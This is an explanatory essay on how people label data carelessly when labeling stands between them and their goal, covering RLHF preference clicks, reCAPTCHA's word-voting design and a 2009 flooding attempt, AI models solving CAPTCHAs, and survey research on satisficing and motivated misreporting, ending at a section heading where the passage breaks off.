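# Annotator effort when labeling stands between a person and their actual goal

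## What changes when a label is something to get past?

AI developers train their systems partly on human judgments, some of which they collect from people who are busy with something else. Someone using ChatGPT to work through a problem may ask a question and get two answers side by side, with the line "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The person wanted an answer and now has a small reading task. *Stupid Feature*, a post on the forum of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, quotes that line and objects to having to choose when the two answers are nearly identical or both wrong. *I like the way you had it before* calls the choice a hindrance and prefers an earlier design that made it quick to dismiss.

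Accounts differ on how binding the choice is. Young, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, reports skipping both answers or picking one at random when short of time. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* describes deleting the chat. Google's *Feedback* page says a similar vote in AI Studio, its tool for developers, is voluntary. A handful of annoyed forum posts can't show how common careless clicks are, but they do illustrate the problem. The person wants to get on with the work, any click lets them, and the click looks the same whether they read both answers or neither.

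### From a click to a trained model

A label is a judgment that someone attaches to a piece of data so that a program can learn from it, such as "this photo contains a bus" or "this comment is abusive". A click on one of two answers is also a label, called a preference comparison, that records which answer the person judged better. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can still recognize one. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on collecting such judgments, that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

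*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up the method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to assign scores that matched their choices. The program controlling the robot or playing the game then trained on those scores, because it needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and paying a person to judge all of it would have cost far too much.

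Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Labelers first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage used no human labels, so the language model learned only from the scores, whether what the reward model had learned from the labelers' choices was right or wrong.

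The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the link between choices and scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and A has a 73% chance. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 103 and 102 give the same probability as 3 and 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF.

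Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people made more probable under the formula. For each comparison, the algorithm computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and changes the reward model to shrink it. The penalty does not depend on how long the person looked at the answers. It is about 0.31 if the reward model already had the chosen answer one point ahead, and about 1.31 if it had that answer one point behind. The pull on the scores is also nearly three times as strong in the second case. So once the reward model has begun to tell good answers from bad, a careless click on the worse answer moves it more than a click on the better one.

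Clicks from ordinary users may not go through every step of this process. Lambert notes that whether developers train on them or only use them to compare models varies by application. OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT lists side-by-side preferences among the measures the company checks when it tests a new model on a small number of users. That update had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that if they give feedback on a response, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if they have otherwise opted out.

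### What the person wants instead

A low-effort label is one a person gives by doing only the work needed to proceed, whether they click at random or use a shortcut. The amount of work needed depends on the person's actual goal and on what stands in the way.

Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that the companies behind them train on the user's selection. The selection is an incidental label, a by-product of something the person was doing for their own reasons. The user wants a picture, and the easiest way to get one is to take the first that is good enough. That choice may be sincere, but it is weak evidence about the pictures the user barely glanced at. Sometimes nobody asks for a judgment, and the developer infers one from a click, an edit or a pause. Such implicit feedback takes no extra effort, because the person is not answering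 a question.

A gated label is one that a person must give before continuing. A familiar example is a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that a website uses to keep out automated programs. The visitor wants the page behind it, and the easiest response is whatever the puzzle will accept. That can still take some care if the website checks the answer. A chatbot that pauses a conversation until the user picks one of two answers will accept either, so the easiest response is to click without reading. Users still have some reason to choose well, because the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer and a bad pick may lead to another round of questions.

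A forced answer leaves no way to skip, decline or report no preference. In Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), raters compare two chatbot responses on a scale from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). A rater who thinks the two are tied has to pick 4 (A is slightly better) or 5 (B is slightly better). The rater wants to finish the item, and on a close pair those two numbers take the least effort. Lambert's textbook chapter notes that developers have reduced such scales to a winner and a loser before training a reward model, which records an indifferent answer the same way as a firm preference. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. A forced answer need not be a gate, since a paid rater may not be trying to get to anything beyond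 the question, and a gate could include a "no preference" button.

Other raters work for pay under time pressure. Their goal is the payment, and the easiest response is the quickest answer that the employer will not reject. Those on piece rates also earn more by reading less, as long as their work is still accepted. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, so this situation may well affect more labels than the problem behind the forum complaints. Paid raters are not necessarily careless, though, and Ouyang and colleagues chose their 40 contractors partly by a screening test.

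### Satisficing

Survey researchers have studied this behavior for decades. They call it satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to pass instead of working out the best one. The term comes from Herbert Simon, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick built a theory of questionnaire answers on it in 1991. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes four steps a careful respondent takes: interpret the question, search memory for relevant information, combine the results into a judgment, and match the judgment to one of the options. Weak satisficers take all four steps with less care. Strong satisficers skip the search and the judgment, read the question superficially, and pick something that looks defensible. When comparing two chatbot answers, a weak satisficer skims both and goes with an impression, while a strong satisficer clicks without weighing them.

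Krosnick expects satisficing to be more likely when the task is harder, the respondent's ability is lower, or their motivation is weaker. Distraction and a fast pace make a task harder, while practice in thinking about the topic adds to ability. Motivation depends on things like fatigue, how much the topic matters to the person, and whether they believe their answers will do any good. A programmer who is shown two long answers halfway through fixing a bug has a hard task and little reason to do it carefully. The programmer probably has enough ability, since they asked the question and have some idea of what a useful answer looks like. The line about making ChatGPT better can be read as an attempt to increase motivation by giving the user a reason to make the effort.

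*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a paper on how the design of a labeling task affects the models trained on its labels, extends the theory from surveys to data labeling. The theory fits well but not perfectly, because people can also give an empty answer without being lazy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no preference to report, for instance when they must rate a routine greeting. More effort would not improve such a label, but allowing annotators to decline might help.

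The shortcuts Krosnick lists are the most important part of his account for training data. Respondents may take the first reasonable option, agree with any statement they are given, or settle on a safe choice such as the midpoint of a scale. In the extreme they pick at random, which, unlike the other shortcuts, doesn't bias the answers in any direction.

### Error that cancels and error that does not

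Random labeling error leans no particular way, so it cancels out as labels are added. Directional error leans the same way across people, so averaging does not remove it. Suppose 1,000 people compare answers A and B. Of these, 700 read both and favor A by 420 votes to 280 (60%). The other 300 do not read the answers.

If those 300 click at random, they add about 150 votes to each side, and A wins by 570 to 430. Chance will usually make their split a little uneven, typically by about 17 votes, which is too few to overturn a lead of 140. With 100,000 voters in the same proportions, the lead grows to 14,000 and the typical imbalance only to about 170. Random error cancels in the sense that the imbalance it causes shrinks relative to the lead. But A's share has still fallen from 60% to 57%, and extra votes of the same quality will not restore it. In Bradley-Terry terms, the gap between the two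 scores shrinks from 0.41 to 0.28, so the reward model gets the order right but underestimates the gap.

Now suppose B is the longer answer, and the 300 all pick it because length looks like thoroughness. B wins by 580 to 420. The score gap becomes −0.32, and the reward model learns to prefer the answer that careful readers liked less. With a hundred times as many voters, A's share would still be 42%, and the reward model would have a hundred times as much evidence for the wrong conclusion.

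Some shared habits are less harmful than this. If the 300 always click the left-hand answer, and the website puts A on the left half the time, their votes split evenly and do no more damage than random clicks. Shuffling doesn't help if they choose by length, because an answer's length is the same on either side of the screen. So the kind of error depends partly on the shortcut and partly on what the designer randomized.

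*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a label as the item's true value plus an error with three sources: the item, such as ambiguous wording; the annotator's stable tendencies; and the situation. It places fatigue and distraction in the situational part, which varies from one occasion to the next even for the same person. This fits tired raters who err in different directions at different times, but it fits less well if tired raters share a habit of choosing the longer answer, because the error then depends on the item and recurs in everyone's labels for it.

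In early RLHF work, Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random, so their predicted probabilities stay between 5% and 95%, however large the gap in scores. This accounts for random error but not systematic bias. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that pooling many answers recovers the signal when people understand the question alike, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that does not distort their choice. At least the last condition is in doubt when people hurry through a label to reach something else. The value of their labels depends on whether low effort leads them to click at random or to share a shortcut. A developer can keep random votes and collect more to average out the error, but collecting more votes based on a shared shortcut would only reinforce the reward model's error.

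## How did CAPTCHAs get accurate labels from people who only wanted to get through?

The best-documented success with gated labels is reCAPTCHA, a service that had website visitors transcribe old books and newspapers while proving they were human. A typical CAPTCHA in the 2000s showed a row of distorted characters that people could read and programs could not. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, estimated that people typed more than 100 million of these a day. To make use of that effort, they replaced the random characters with words from scanned pages that software had failed to read. In the first year, visitors who had come to buy tickets or open an email account solved more than 1.2 billion of the new puzzles and deciphered over 440 million words.

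### One word through the vote

First, two optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which convert pictures of text into text, each read every scanned page. reCAPTCHA marked a word as suspicious if the programs disagreed on it or produced something that was not in an English dictionary. At least one program had misread about 96% of the suspicious words, while both had read 99.74% of the others correctly. So visitors spent almost all their effort on words that needed it.

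reCAPTCHA then distorted the suspicious word and showed it next to a control word, whose answer it already knew, in random order. Visitors had to type both. If they got the control word right, they passed, and their other answer counted as a guess at the unknown word. If they got it wrong, they had to try again and the guess did not count. The control words were themselves words that both programs had failed to read. There were more than 100,000 of them, so a program guessing at random would pass about once in 100,000 tries.

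Each visitor's guess was worth one vote, and each program's reading was worth half a vote. A spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to win. Suppose the word is "modern", and the ink has run so that the "r" and "n" touch. One program reads "modern" and the other "modem", so each spelling starts with half a vote. The first visitor gets the control word right and types "modern", which now has 1.5 votes. The second gets the control word wrong, so that visitor's guess doesn't count. The third gets it right and types "modem", which now also has 1.5. The fourth gets it right and types "modern", which wins with 2.5.

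About 68% of words needed only two human answers, which happens when the first two visitors agree with each other and with one of the two text-recognition programs. If neither program had read the word correctly, three visitors had to agree on it. When the first three visitors agreed with each other and with neither program, the word also became a control word for later visitors. Anyone who could not read a pair of words could press a button to get a new one, and after six such refusals without an accepted spelling, reCAPTCHA discarded the word as unreadable.

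The vote could still choose the wrong spelling, as it would have if the first two visitors had both read "modem". Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that people make "a variety of predictable mistakes", and they added a final processing step to correct for them. Even a task as simple as copying a word had some directional error that the voting did not remove.

### How accurate were the labels?

To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles published between 1860 and 1970. reCAPTCHA got 216 of the 24,080 words wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%. A standard OCR program on its own got 3,976 wrong, an accuracy of 83.5%. The professionals' transcripts originally contained 189 errors, so people trying to get to a web page did nearly as well as professional transcribers.

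The 99.1% accuracy is for whole articles, but visitors typed only the suspicious words, which made up about a quarter of a typical book. If the articles had the same share and all 216 errors were in those words, the visitors' labels were still about 96% accurate. The real figure is probably higher, because the most common errors arose when the OCR programs split the text wrongly or missed words, before any visitor saw them.

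The extra work took visitors almost no additional time. A reCAPTCHA took 13.06 seconds on average and a conventional CAPTCHA 13.51, a difference small enough to be chance, because two English words take about as long to type as seven random letters. Visitors passed 96.1% of the time, but those who retried within 30 seconds of a failure passed only 89.9% of the time. Haste may explain some of that drop, but people who fail once are also more likely to have poor eyesight or weak English, and success rates tended to be lower in countries where English is not the native language. Whatever the cause, when a visitor got the control word wrong, the system did not count their guess at the other word in the vote.

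### Why cheating saved no time

Suppose a visitor types one word properly and junk for the other. They don't know which word is the control, so they have a 50% chance of passing. Each attempt takes about half as long, say 6.5 seconds instead of 13, but they need two attempts on average, which brings the total back to 13 seconds, plus the wait for a new puzzle after each failure. Typing both words properly is at least as quick, so someone who only wants to get through has no reason to type junk.

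This works only because a printed word has one correct spelling. The designers could therefore check an answer against a known one and treat disagreement between visitors as a sign that someone had made a mistake. The refusal button also helped, because without it visitors would have had to guess at illegible words, and their guesses would have counted as votes.

The voting also relied on visitors making their mistakes independently. Suppose each visitor mistypes 4% of words, and two people who mistype the same word produce the same wrong spelling one time in ten. The chance that the first two visitors agree on a wrong spelling is then 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.1, or about 1 in 6,000. But if the ink has run so badly that half the readers see "modern" as "modem", the chance is 1 in 4. reCAPTCHA gave each visitor a different random distortion of the word, which should have made some shared misreadings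 less likely, but the damage on the original page was the same for everyone.

Goodwill may also have helped. Von Ahn and colleagues say that some users accepted the puzzles more readily because solving them helped digitize books, and cite the many blog posts that praised the project. But people who blog about a CAPTCHA are not typical visitors, and the design didn't depend on anyone sharing their enthusiasm.

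### The flooding attempt of 2009

The control word protects the labels only while visitors can't tell which word it is. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* describes how, in 2009, a group from the online collective Anonymous set out to rig *Time* magazine's poll of the world's most influential people so that the first letters of the top names would spell a message. The group's programs were casting thousands of votes a minute until, about two weeks before the results, *Time* added reCAPTCHA, which stopped them at once.

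The group tried to read the puzzles with OCR software and gave up after a few days. They then realized that one of the two words was unchecked, and that they could often tell which because it looked harder to read. They planned to type the control word correctly and the same rude word for the other, thousands of times. If the rude word became the accepted answer for enough scanned words, a program could get through by typing it.

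Von Ahn told Music Machinery that this could not work because reCAPTCHA was serving over 400 million puzzles a week and sending each word to several random users. He said the attackers would have needed to solve at least 100 times more than the roughly 200,000 puzzles they did. A rough calculation supports this. Even if they had typed the rude word in all 200,000 within a week, they would have supplied only 1 in 2,000 answers. Neither OCR program would have read the rude word, so it needed three human votes. The chance that a word's first three answers all came from the group was about 1 in 8 billion, and reCAPTCHA was probably settling something like 150 million words a week, so the attack most likely would not have corrupted any. With 100 times as many entries, the chance rises to 1 in 8,000, which would corrupt thousands of words a week.

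Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, added in the comments that the service had filters for people who always typed offensive answers. Another commenter pointed out that the group could have used "cabbage" instead. Maurer replied that a false result was "essentially impossible" even without the filters. The 2008 paper also covered such an attack and put the odds of success at 1 in 10^15, but that figure assumed an attacker who was guessing the control words, which the *Time* voters could read. The voters failed because people who answered honestly vastly outnumbered them.

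The group then tried to save effort by typing only the word they believed was the control. According to Music Machinery, this doubled their speed, although Maurer said that people were only so-so at picking the right word. The group instructed voters to type both words when they looked alike, because deciding between them took longer than typing both. With a stripped-down voting page, the fastest members managed about 30 votes a minute.

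The group did get its message into the final results by hand. Replying to Scott C (2009), in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, the reCAPTCHA team said this had taken hundreds of hours, and that the group had cast tens of millions of votes before the puzzles appeared. So the hidden test could be exploited, but doing so took practice. Someone opening one email account has no reason to learn how to spot a control word, but a person who solves thousands of CAPTCHAs does, and so might a paid rater who sees the same kind of test item every day.

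### Pictures instead of words

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and began using street photographs from Street View in it in 2012. *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2025) describes the version that followed in 2014. Visitors click a checkbox while software analyzes their behavior, and those who seem suspicious are shown a set of pictures and asked, for example, to select every one that contains a certain object.

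Google has been open about the general purpose. *Creation of Value*, a copy of its reCAPTCHA page, lists "annotating images, and building machine learning datasets" among the uses of people's answers. The software company WingArc quotes the same sentence from Google's developer site, and thinks it highly likely, though impossible to know for sure, that the clicks also help with self-driving cars. But there appears to be no public paper on picture CAPTCHAs that, like the 2008 paper, gives a voting rule and an error rate for the finished labels. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik say that Google sells the labels, which they value at between $8.75 billion and $32.3 billion. Their evidence is the price list of a Google data-labeling service, which shows what customers paid for labels but not that any came from CAPTCHAs.

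Accurate labels are also harder to get for pictures than for words. If the mirror of a bus pokes into the next square, it's unclear whether that square contains a bus. A visitor who wants to get through will try to guess which answer the checker accepts, whatever they think themselves. If the accepted answers come from earlier visitors, as they did for reCAPTCHA's newer control words, a common habit of ignoring mirrors could become the standard that everyone else has to meet. The labels would then be very consistent without being more accurate.

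In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues paid 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Half of the workers knew that this was the task, while the other half believed they were testing account creation and met a CAPTCHA each time they submitted a form. The second group took 26.7% longer on average, and 57.5% longer on one version of the checkbox. The extra time isn't evidence of greater care, because this group also had more work to do and received different pay, and the researchers suggest that their attention may have flagged.

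The researchers then ran a smaller study of how many people gave up. Of 574 who started, 174 (30%) quit before the end, and those in the account-creation version were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. Doubling the pay halved quitting among the account creators but increased it by half among the CAPTCHA solvers. This is hard to explain and may be partly chance, since only about 100 people finished in each group. The account creators were paid workers making fake accounts, so the rates may not carry over to people who need a real one. Still, people can leave when a labeling task blocks their way, and those who leave provide no labels. Who stays hardly matters when the label is the spelling of a word, but it could matter a good deal for a question of taste, because patient and impatient people may like different things.

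In the 2025 study, people who created an account or recovered a password at a computing school of the University of California, Irvine, had to pass a reCAPTCHA. The study ran for 13 months, and they did not know they were in it. The 3,625 identified users were mostly students. They passed 93% of the image puzzles and took about 10 seconds, compared with 81% and 15 to 26 seconds for the paid workers in 2023. People with a goal of their own therefore did no worse than people paid to solve CAPTCHAs, though students on a fast campus network are probably quicker than most.

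Context made only a small difference. Users took an average of 1.67 seconds to click the checkbox when recovering a password and 1.96 seconds when creating an account. But 90% of those recovering a password had already met the checkbox when they created their account, so practice may account for the gap. On image puzzles, which left more room for error, there was no significant difference between the two services. None of these figures measures label quality directly. A pass means Google's checker accepted the answer, and neither study could measure people's accuracy on pictures that Google did not already have an answer for.

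### When programs can pass too

reCAPTCHA's designers took a correct control word as evidence that a person was typing. In 2008 that was reasonable. Programs that could read some conventional CAPTCHAs more than 90% of the time failed on reCAPTCHA every time. By 2014, automated tools were reading distorted text with over 99% accuracy. Searles and Tsudik (2023), in *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"*, set published attacks beside the results of the Mechanical Turk study and found programs ahead on pictures as well, by 85% to 81% on reCAPTCHA and by 98% to between 71% and 81% on hCAPTCHA, a rival service.

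Those attacks used purpose-built programs, but general AI models can now do much of the same work. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of simulated CAPTCHA. Four models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, transcribed distorted text correctly every time. The top two models scored 98% on choosing pictures by category, the task closest to reCAPTCHA's, but the top score on a harder version was 70%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average across all ten kinds, at 90%.

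Scores fell sharply when the simulated website also checked how the model had moved and clicked. The best average was then 45%, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to about 24% on the same kinds of puzzle. Single puzzles can also still defeat strong models. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a powerful Claude model that repeatedly searched the same images for the odd shape out until the puzzle expired. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes the same incident, which comes from a security report by Anthropic, Claude's developer. It is one transcript, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

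Programs that pass as people are a problem for labeling even when they answer well, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A model that gets 98% of categories right may well label pictures better than a hurried person, but if three visitors to a puzzle are all that model, their three votes are worth little more than one. reCAPTCHA gave software half a vote and required people to outvote it, but a program that passes as a person gets a full vote on every visit. Checking mouse movements can keep some of these programs out, but it doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate.

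There is also less reason to collect such labels. The original reCAPTCHA was useful because people could read words that software could not, but software has mostly caught up on text and simple pictures. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) says that silent background checks will replace puzzles for most users and that websites can ask suspicious visitors to scan a QR code. Neither method produces an image label. *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that the websites using reCAPTCHA, not Google, now decide how their visitors' personal data is used. This makes it less likely, but still possible, that Google uses today's answers as training data.

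### What a preference comparison lacks

A chatbot that makes users pick one of two answers before continuing also puts labeling between them and their goal, but it has very little of what made reCAPTCHA accurate. There is often no single right choice, so a user who disagrees with the majority may have been careless or may want something different from an answer.

The developer also has no right answer to test the user against, because it can't know in advance which of two new replies to the user's own question is better. Any click therefore gets through. Employers of paid raters can mix in control items with an obvious answer, but a user in the middle of a conversation would notice a question they hadn't asked.

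reCAPTCHA also sent each word to several people, whereas usually only one person sees a given pair of chatbot answers. Votes are averaged only later, when the reward model learns from thousands of different pairs, and this doesn't correct habits people share, such as choosing the longer answer. Some interfaces have a skip button, and one would be easy to add to the rest, but it only helps if skipping is no more trouble than clicking on an answer at random.

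The largest difference is how much time a user can save by being careless. Reading two 300-word answers takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, while clicking on one takes about a second. Careless users therefore save nearly all of that time and always get through, whereas careless visitors saved nothing on reCAPTCHA. Many users will read both answers anyway because they need the information, but then they are careful because the answer interests them, not because of the gate.

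## Do people shade their answers when one answer means more work?

In a preference comparison, clicking on one answer takes no more work than clicking on the other, but with many other labels, one choice takes more work. Suppose a thumbs-down opens a form for explaining what went wrong, while a thumbs-up lets the user carry on. Someone in a hurry then has a reason to click thumbs-up whatever they think of the answer. The resulting errors would lean toward thumbs-up, because it is less work for everyone.

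Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting, which means giving a false answer to shorten a questionnaire. In a chapter of *Survey Measurements* (Engel, 2015), Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman distinguish it from the better-known problem of people hiding embarrassing facts, such as drug use. Even a question about buying a shirt can trigger it if the person has noticed which answer leads to more questions. They add that interviewers may also prompt or record wrong answers to finish sooner.

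### Saying no to skip the follow-ups

Most of the evidence comes from filter questions, which determine whether a respondent gets follow-up questions. For example, people who say yes to "Have you ever held a full-time job?" then have to say when they held it, how many hours a week they worked and in what industry. Researchers randomly assign people to one of two formats and compare how often they say yes. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come straight after each yes, so people soon learn that a yes means more questions. In the grouped format, all the filter questions come first, so people don't learn this until they have answered them.

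Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, compared asking follow-ups immediately after each filter question with asking all the filter questions first. Most of the topics were ones that few people would find sensitive. The format generally changed people's answers, and the difference was larger when there were more filter questions or the follow-ups were harder. Both patterns fit the idea that people learn to avoid work. But when the researchers checked some of the answers against outside data, they found no evidence that the grouped format had made the filter answers more accurate.

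This left room for another explanation. Some people tend to say yes to any yes/no question, a habit called acquiescence, and the grouped format might have collected more of these habitual yeses. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) ran a telephone survey in Germany to separate the two explanations. They drew 12,400 adults from government labor records, and about 2,400 completed the interview (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020, *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*). It had 18 filter questions about clothing purchases, past jobs and sources of income, with four follow-ups for each yes, so someone who always said no would answer 18 questions and someone who always said yes would answer 90.

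The researchers used the records to check whether people had answered truthfully. They found strong support for motivated misreporting and less for acquiescence. Eckman and colleagues describe their results as the first clear evidence that the grouped format produces more accurate answers, although they also found that people do not always underreport. The results may conflict with the 2011 result because the two teams could check different answers.

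The same thing happens when people report how many times something has happened to them. In *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*, Eckman and Kreuter (2018) analyzed a web survey that asked 1,102 people in Germany about every employer they had worked for and every place they had lived. Half of them first gave a total and then answered four questions about each item. The others answered the four questions about one employer or place, and the survey then asked whether there was another. This second group could see that each additional item would mean four more questions, and they reported about one fewer item on average, a large effect given that the average across both groups was about three.

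Among the 679 people who let the researchers look up their employment records, totals given in advance were more often correct than counts built up one job at a time, even though going job by job should have helped people remember. The one-at-a-time group also had many more underreports. Part of the difference in the employer section may come from an extra filter question, "Have you ever been employed?", which only that group had to answer. But the section on places lived had no such question and showed the same pattern.

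Some people were willing to do extra work. At the end of the survey, people who had given a total in advance were asked whether they had left anything out. Although they knew by then that each addition would bring four more questions, 22% added at least one employer or place. But only 9% of those invited completed the survey, so the sample may have been unusually cooperative.

The extra work can be much greater than four questions. *Using Digital Technologies in Clinical HIV Research* describes a daily phone diary about the sexual behavior of adolescent males. Participants who reported no partners answered 38 questions, while those who reported the maximum of five could face 748. Participants tended to report fewer partners than they had.

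### How common is it?

Experiments show that the format can change answers, but the size of the problem in ordinary surveys is harder to measure. *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of her research, puts the underreporting of household purchases at about 5 percentage points in the first round of interviews for the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. The survey's results feed into the official measure of inflation.

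Eckman and a colleague tested whether the problem grows as people return for later rounds and learn how the questionnaire works. Among more than 10,000 people who took part in four rounds, they found no decline in the quality of answers, which tended to improve. People may forget the questionnaire's structure between interviews, or they may get better at reporting their spending, and that improvement would hide any extra shading.

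Bach and colleagues found only limited evidence that the format affected reluctant respondents more than willing ones. They used four sets of survey data from the Netherlands, the United States and Germany, and measured reluctance by estimating how likely each person had been to respond at all. This suggests that recruiting more willing people for a labeling task may not help much if one answer still means more work than the other.

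When the extra work is hidden until later, people skip more of it. In the study of employers and places lived, people who gave a total in advance left an average of 0.6 of the four follow-ups unanswered for the first item and 1.9 by the fifth. Among those who reported items one at a time, the average started slightly below 0.5 and fell below 0.3. People who gave a total first saved by skipping details some of the effort they would otherwise have saved by underreporting.

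Difficulty also plays a part, so a bad answer to a delayed follow-up question may come from someone who is trying. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* (Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson, 2018) reports on 59 interviews using questions from the expenditure survey. With the grouped format, which delays the follow-ups, some people had forgotten saying yes to an item by the time its follow-ups came, and others gave details of the wrong purchase. Of 15 people who tried both formats, ten strongly preferred to answer the follow-ups right away.

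### Labeling tweets

Data labeling also has choices where one answer means more work. In the experiment reported in *Annotation Sensitivity*, 917 paid annotators labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each annotator labeled up to 50 tweets in one of five versions of the task. One version used a single screen, where annotators could select hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The other four asked about the two categories on separate screens.

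Annotators who used the single screen marked the fewest tweets as offensive (51.6%) and as hate speech (26.8%). With separate screens, the rates ranged from 54.4% to 59.0% for offensive and from 28.2% to 33.5% for hate speech. This fits with shading, because on the single screen it takes two clicks to select both labels and one to select neither. But it is weaker evidence than the filter-question experiments, because separate screens also make annotators consider each question in its own right, which could raise the rates even if nobody using the single screen avoided work. There is also no record of which tweets are truly offensive, so nobody can say which version produced the most accurate labels.

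The order of the questions also affected the answers. Annotators who checked all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language marked 54.4% as offensive. Those who looked for offensive language first marked 59.0%. The researchers suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second pass. If so, tired annotators tended to err by leaving tweets unmarked.

### Correcting an AI's figures

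In many labeling projects, an AI system now proposes a label and a person checks it. Accepting the proposal takes one click, while rejecting it often means supplying a better label. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this difference in a randomized experiment with 2,784 US workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies.

Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure with a question like "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain, such as those from business travel. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so they could control where the errors fell and make them resemble mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task. They also had correct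 values from experts for every table.

The experiment varied three things independently, which produced eight groups. Half the workers had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Half saw three correct figures at the start, and half saw three wrong ones. Half were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where every worker saw four wrong figures and three correct ones.

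Workers who had to type corrections marked fewer figures as wrong. They accepted more of the wrong figures, as the surveys suggested they would, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for workers who didn't have to type anything. This difference was statistically significant before adjustment (p = 0.028), but it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. The drop in corrections remained after the adjustment.

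Labels can shift in one direction without becoming less accurate. In this example, the 100 workers in each condition together judge 400 wrong figures and 300 right ones. The counts below are invented, but they give the accuracies that Beck and colleagues found.

| | No typing | Typing required |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong figures accepted (of 400) | 140 | 150 |
| Right figures rejected (of 300) | 100 | 76 |
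| Total mistakes | 240 | 226 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 68% |
| Figures accepted in all | 340 | 374 |

The typing requirement adds 10 wrong acceptances and removes 24 wrong rejections, so accuracy goes up. But only 300 of the figures are right, and workers accept 40 too many without typing and 74 too many with it. The excess grows because there are more wrong acceptances and fewer wrong rejections to offset them. A model trained on the typed labels would therefore learn from fewer errors overall, but those labels would overstate how often the AI was right by more than the untyped ones.

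Which condition is better depends on what the labels are for. If the AI's suggestions are nearly always right, reluctance to reject them prevents many needless changes. But a company usually pays for human checking to catch the few wrong suggestions, and more workers let those through when they are reluctant to reject.

Avoiding work may be only part of the explanation. Someone who wrongly rejects a correct figure and then has to type the right one must go back to the table, where they may find the same number and change their mind. Having to type a correction may therefore have made some workers more careful while discouraging others from marking errors. Beck and colleagues call the tendency to avoid work weak, and suggest having one group mark errors and another correct them, so that finding a mistake doesn't create extra work for the person who finds it.

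The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions swayed people. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work by Fort and Sagot on labeling parts of speech, which found that people's mistakes were more systematic when they corrected a program's output than when they labeled from scratch. The task was also short, at ten tables, and people could well be more tempted to accept a doubtful figure after several hundred.

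### Bonuses, time and difficulty

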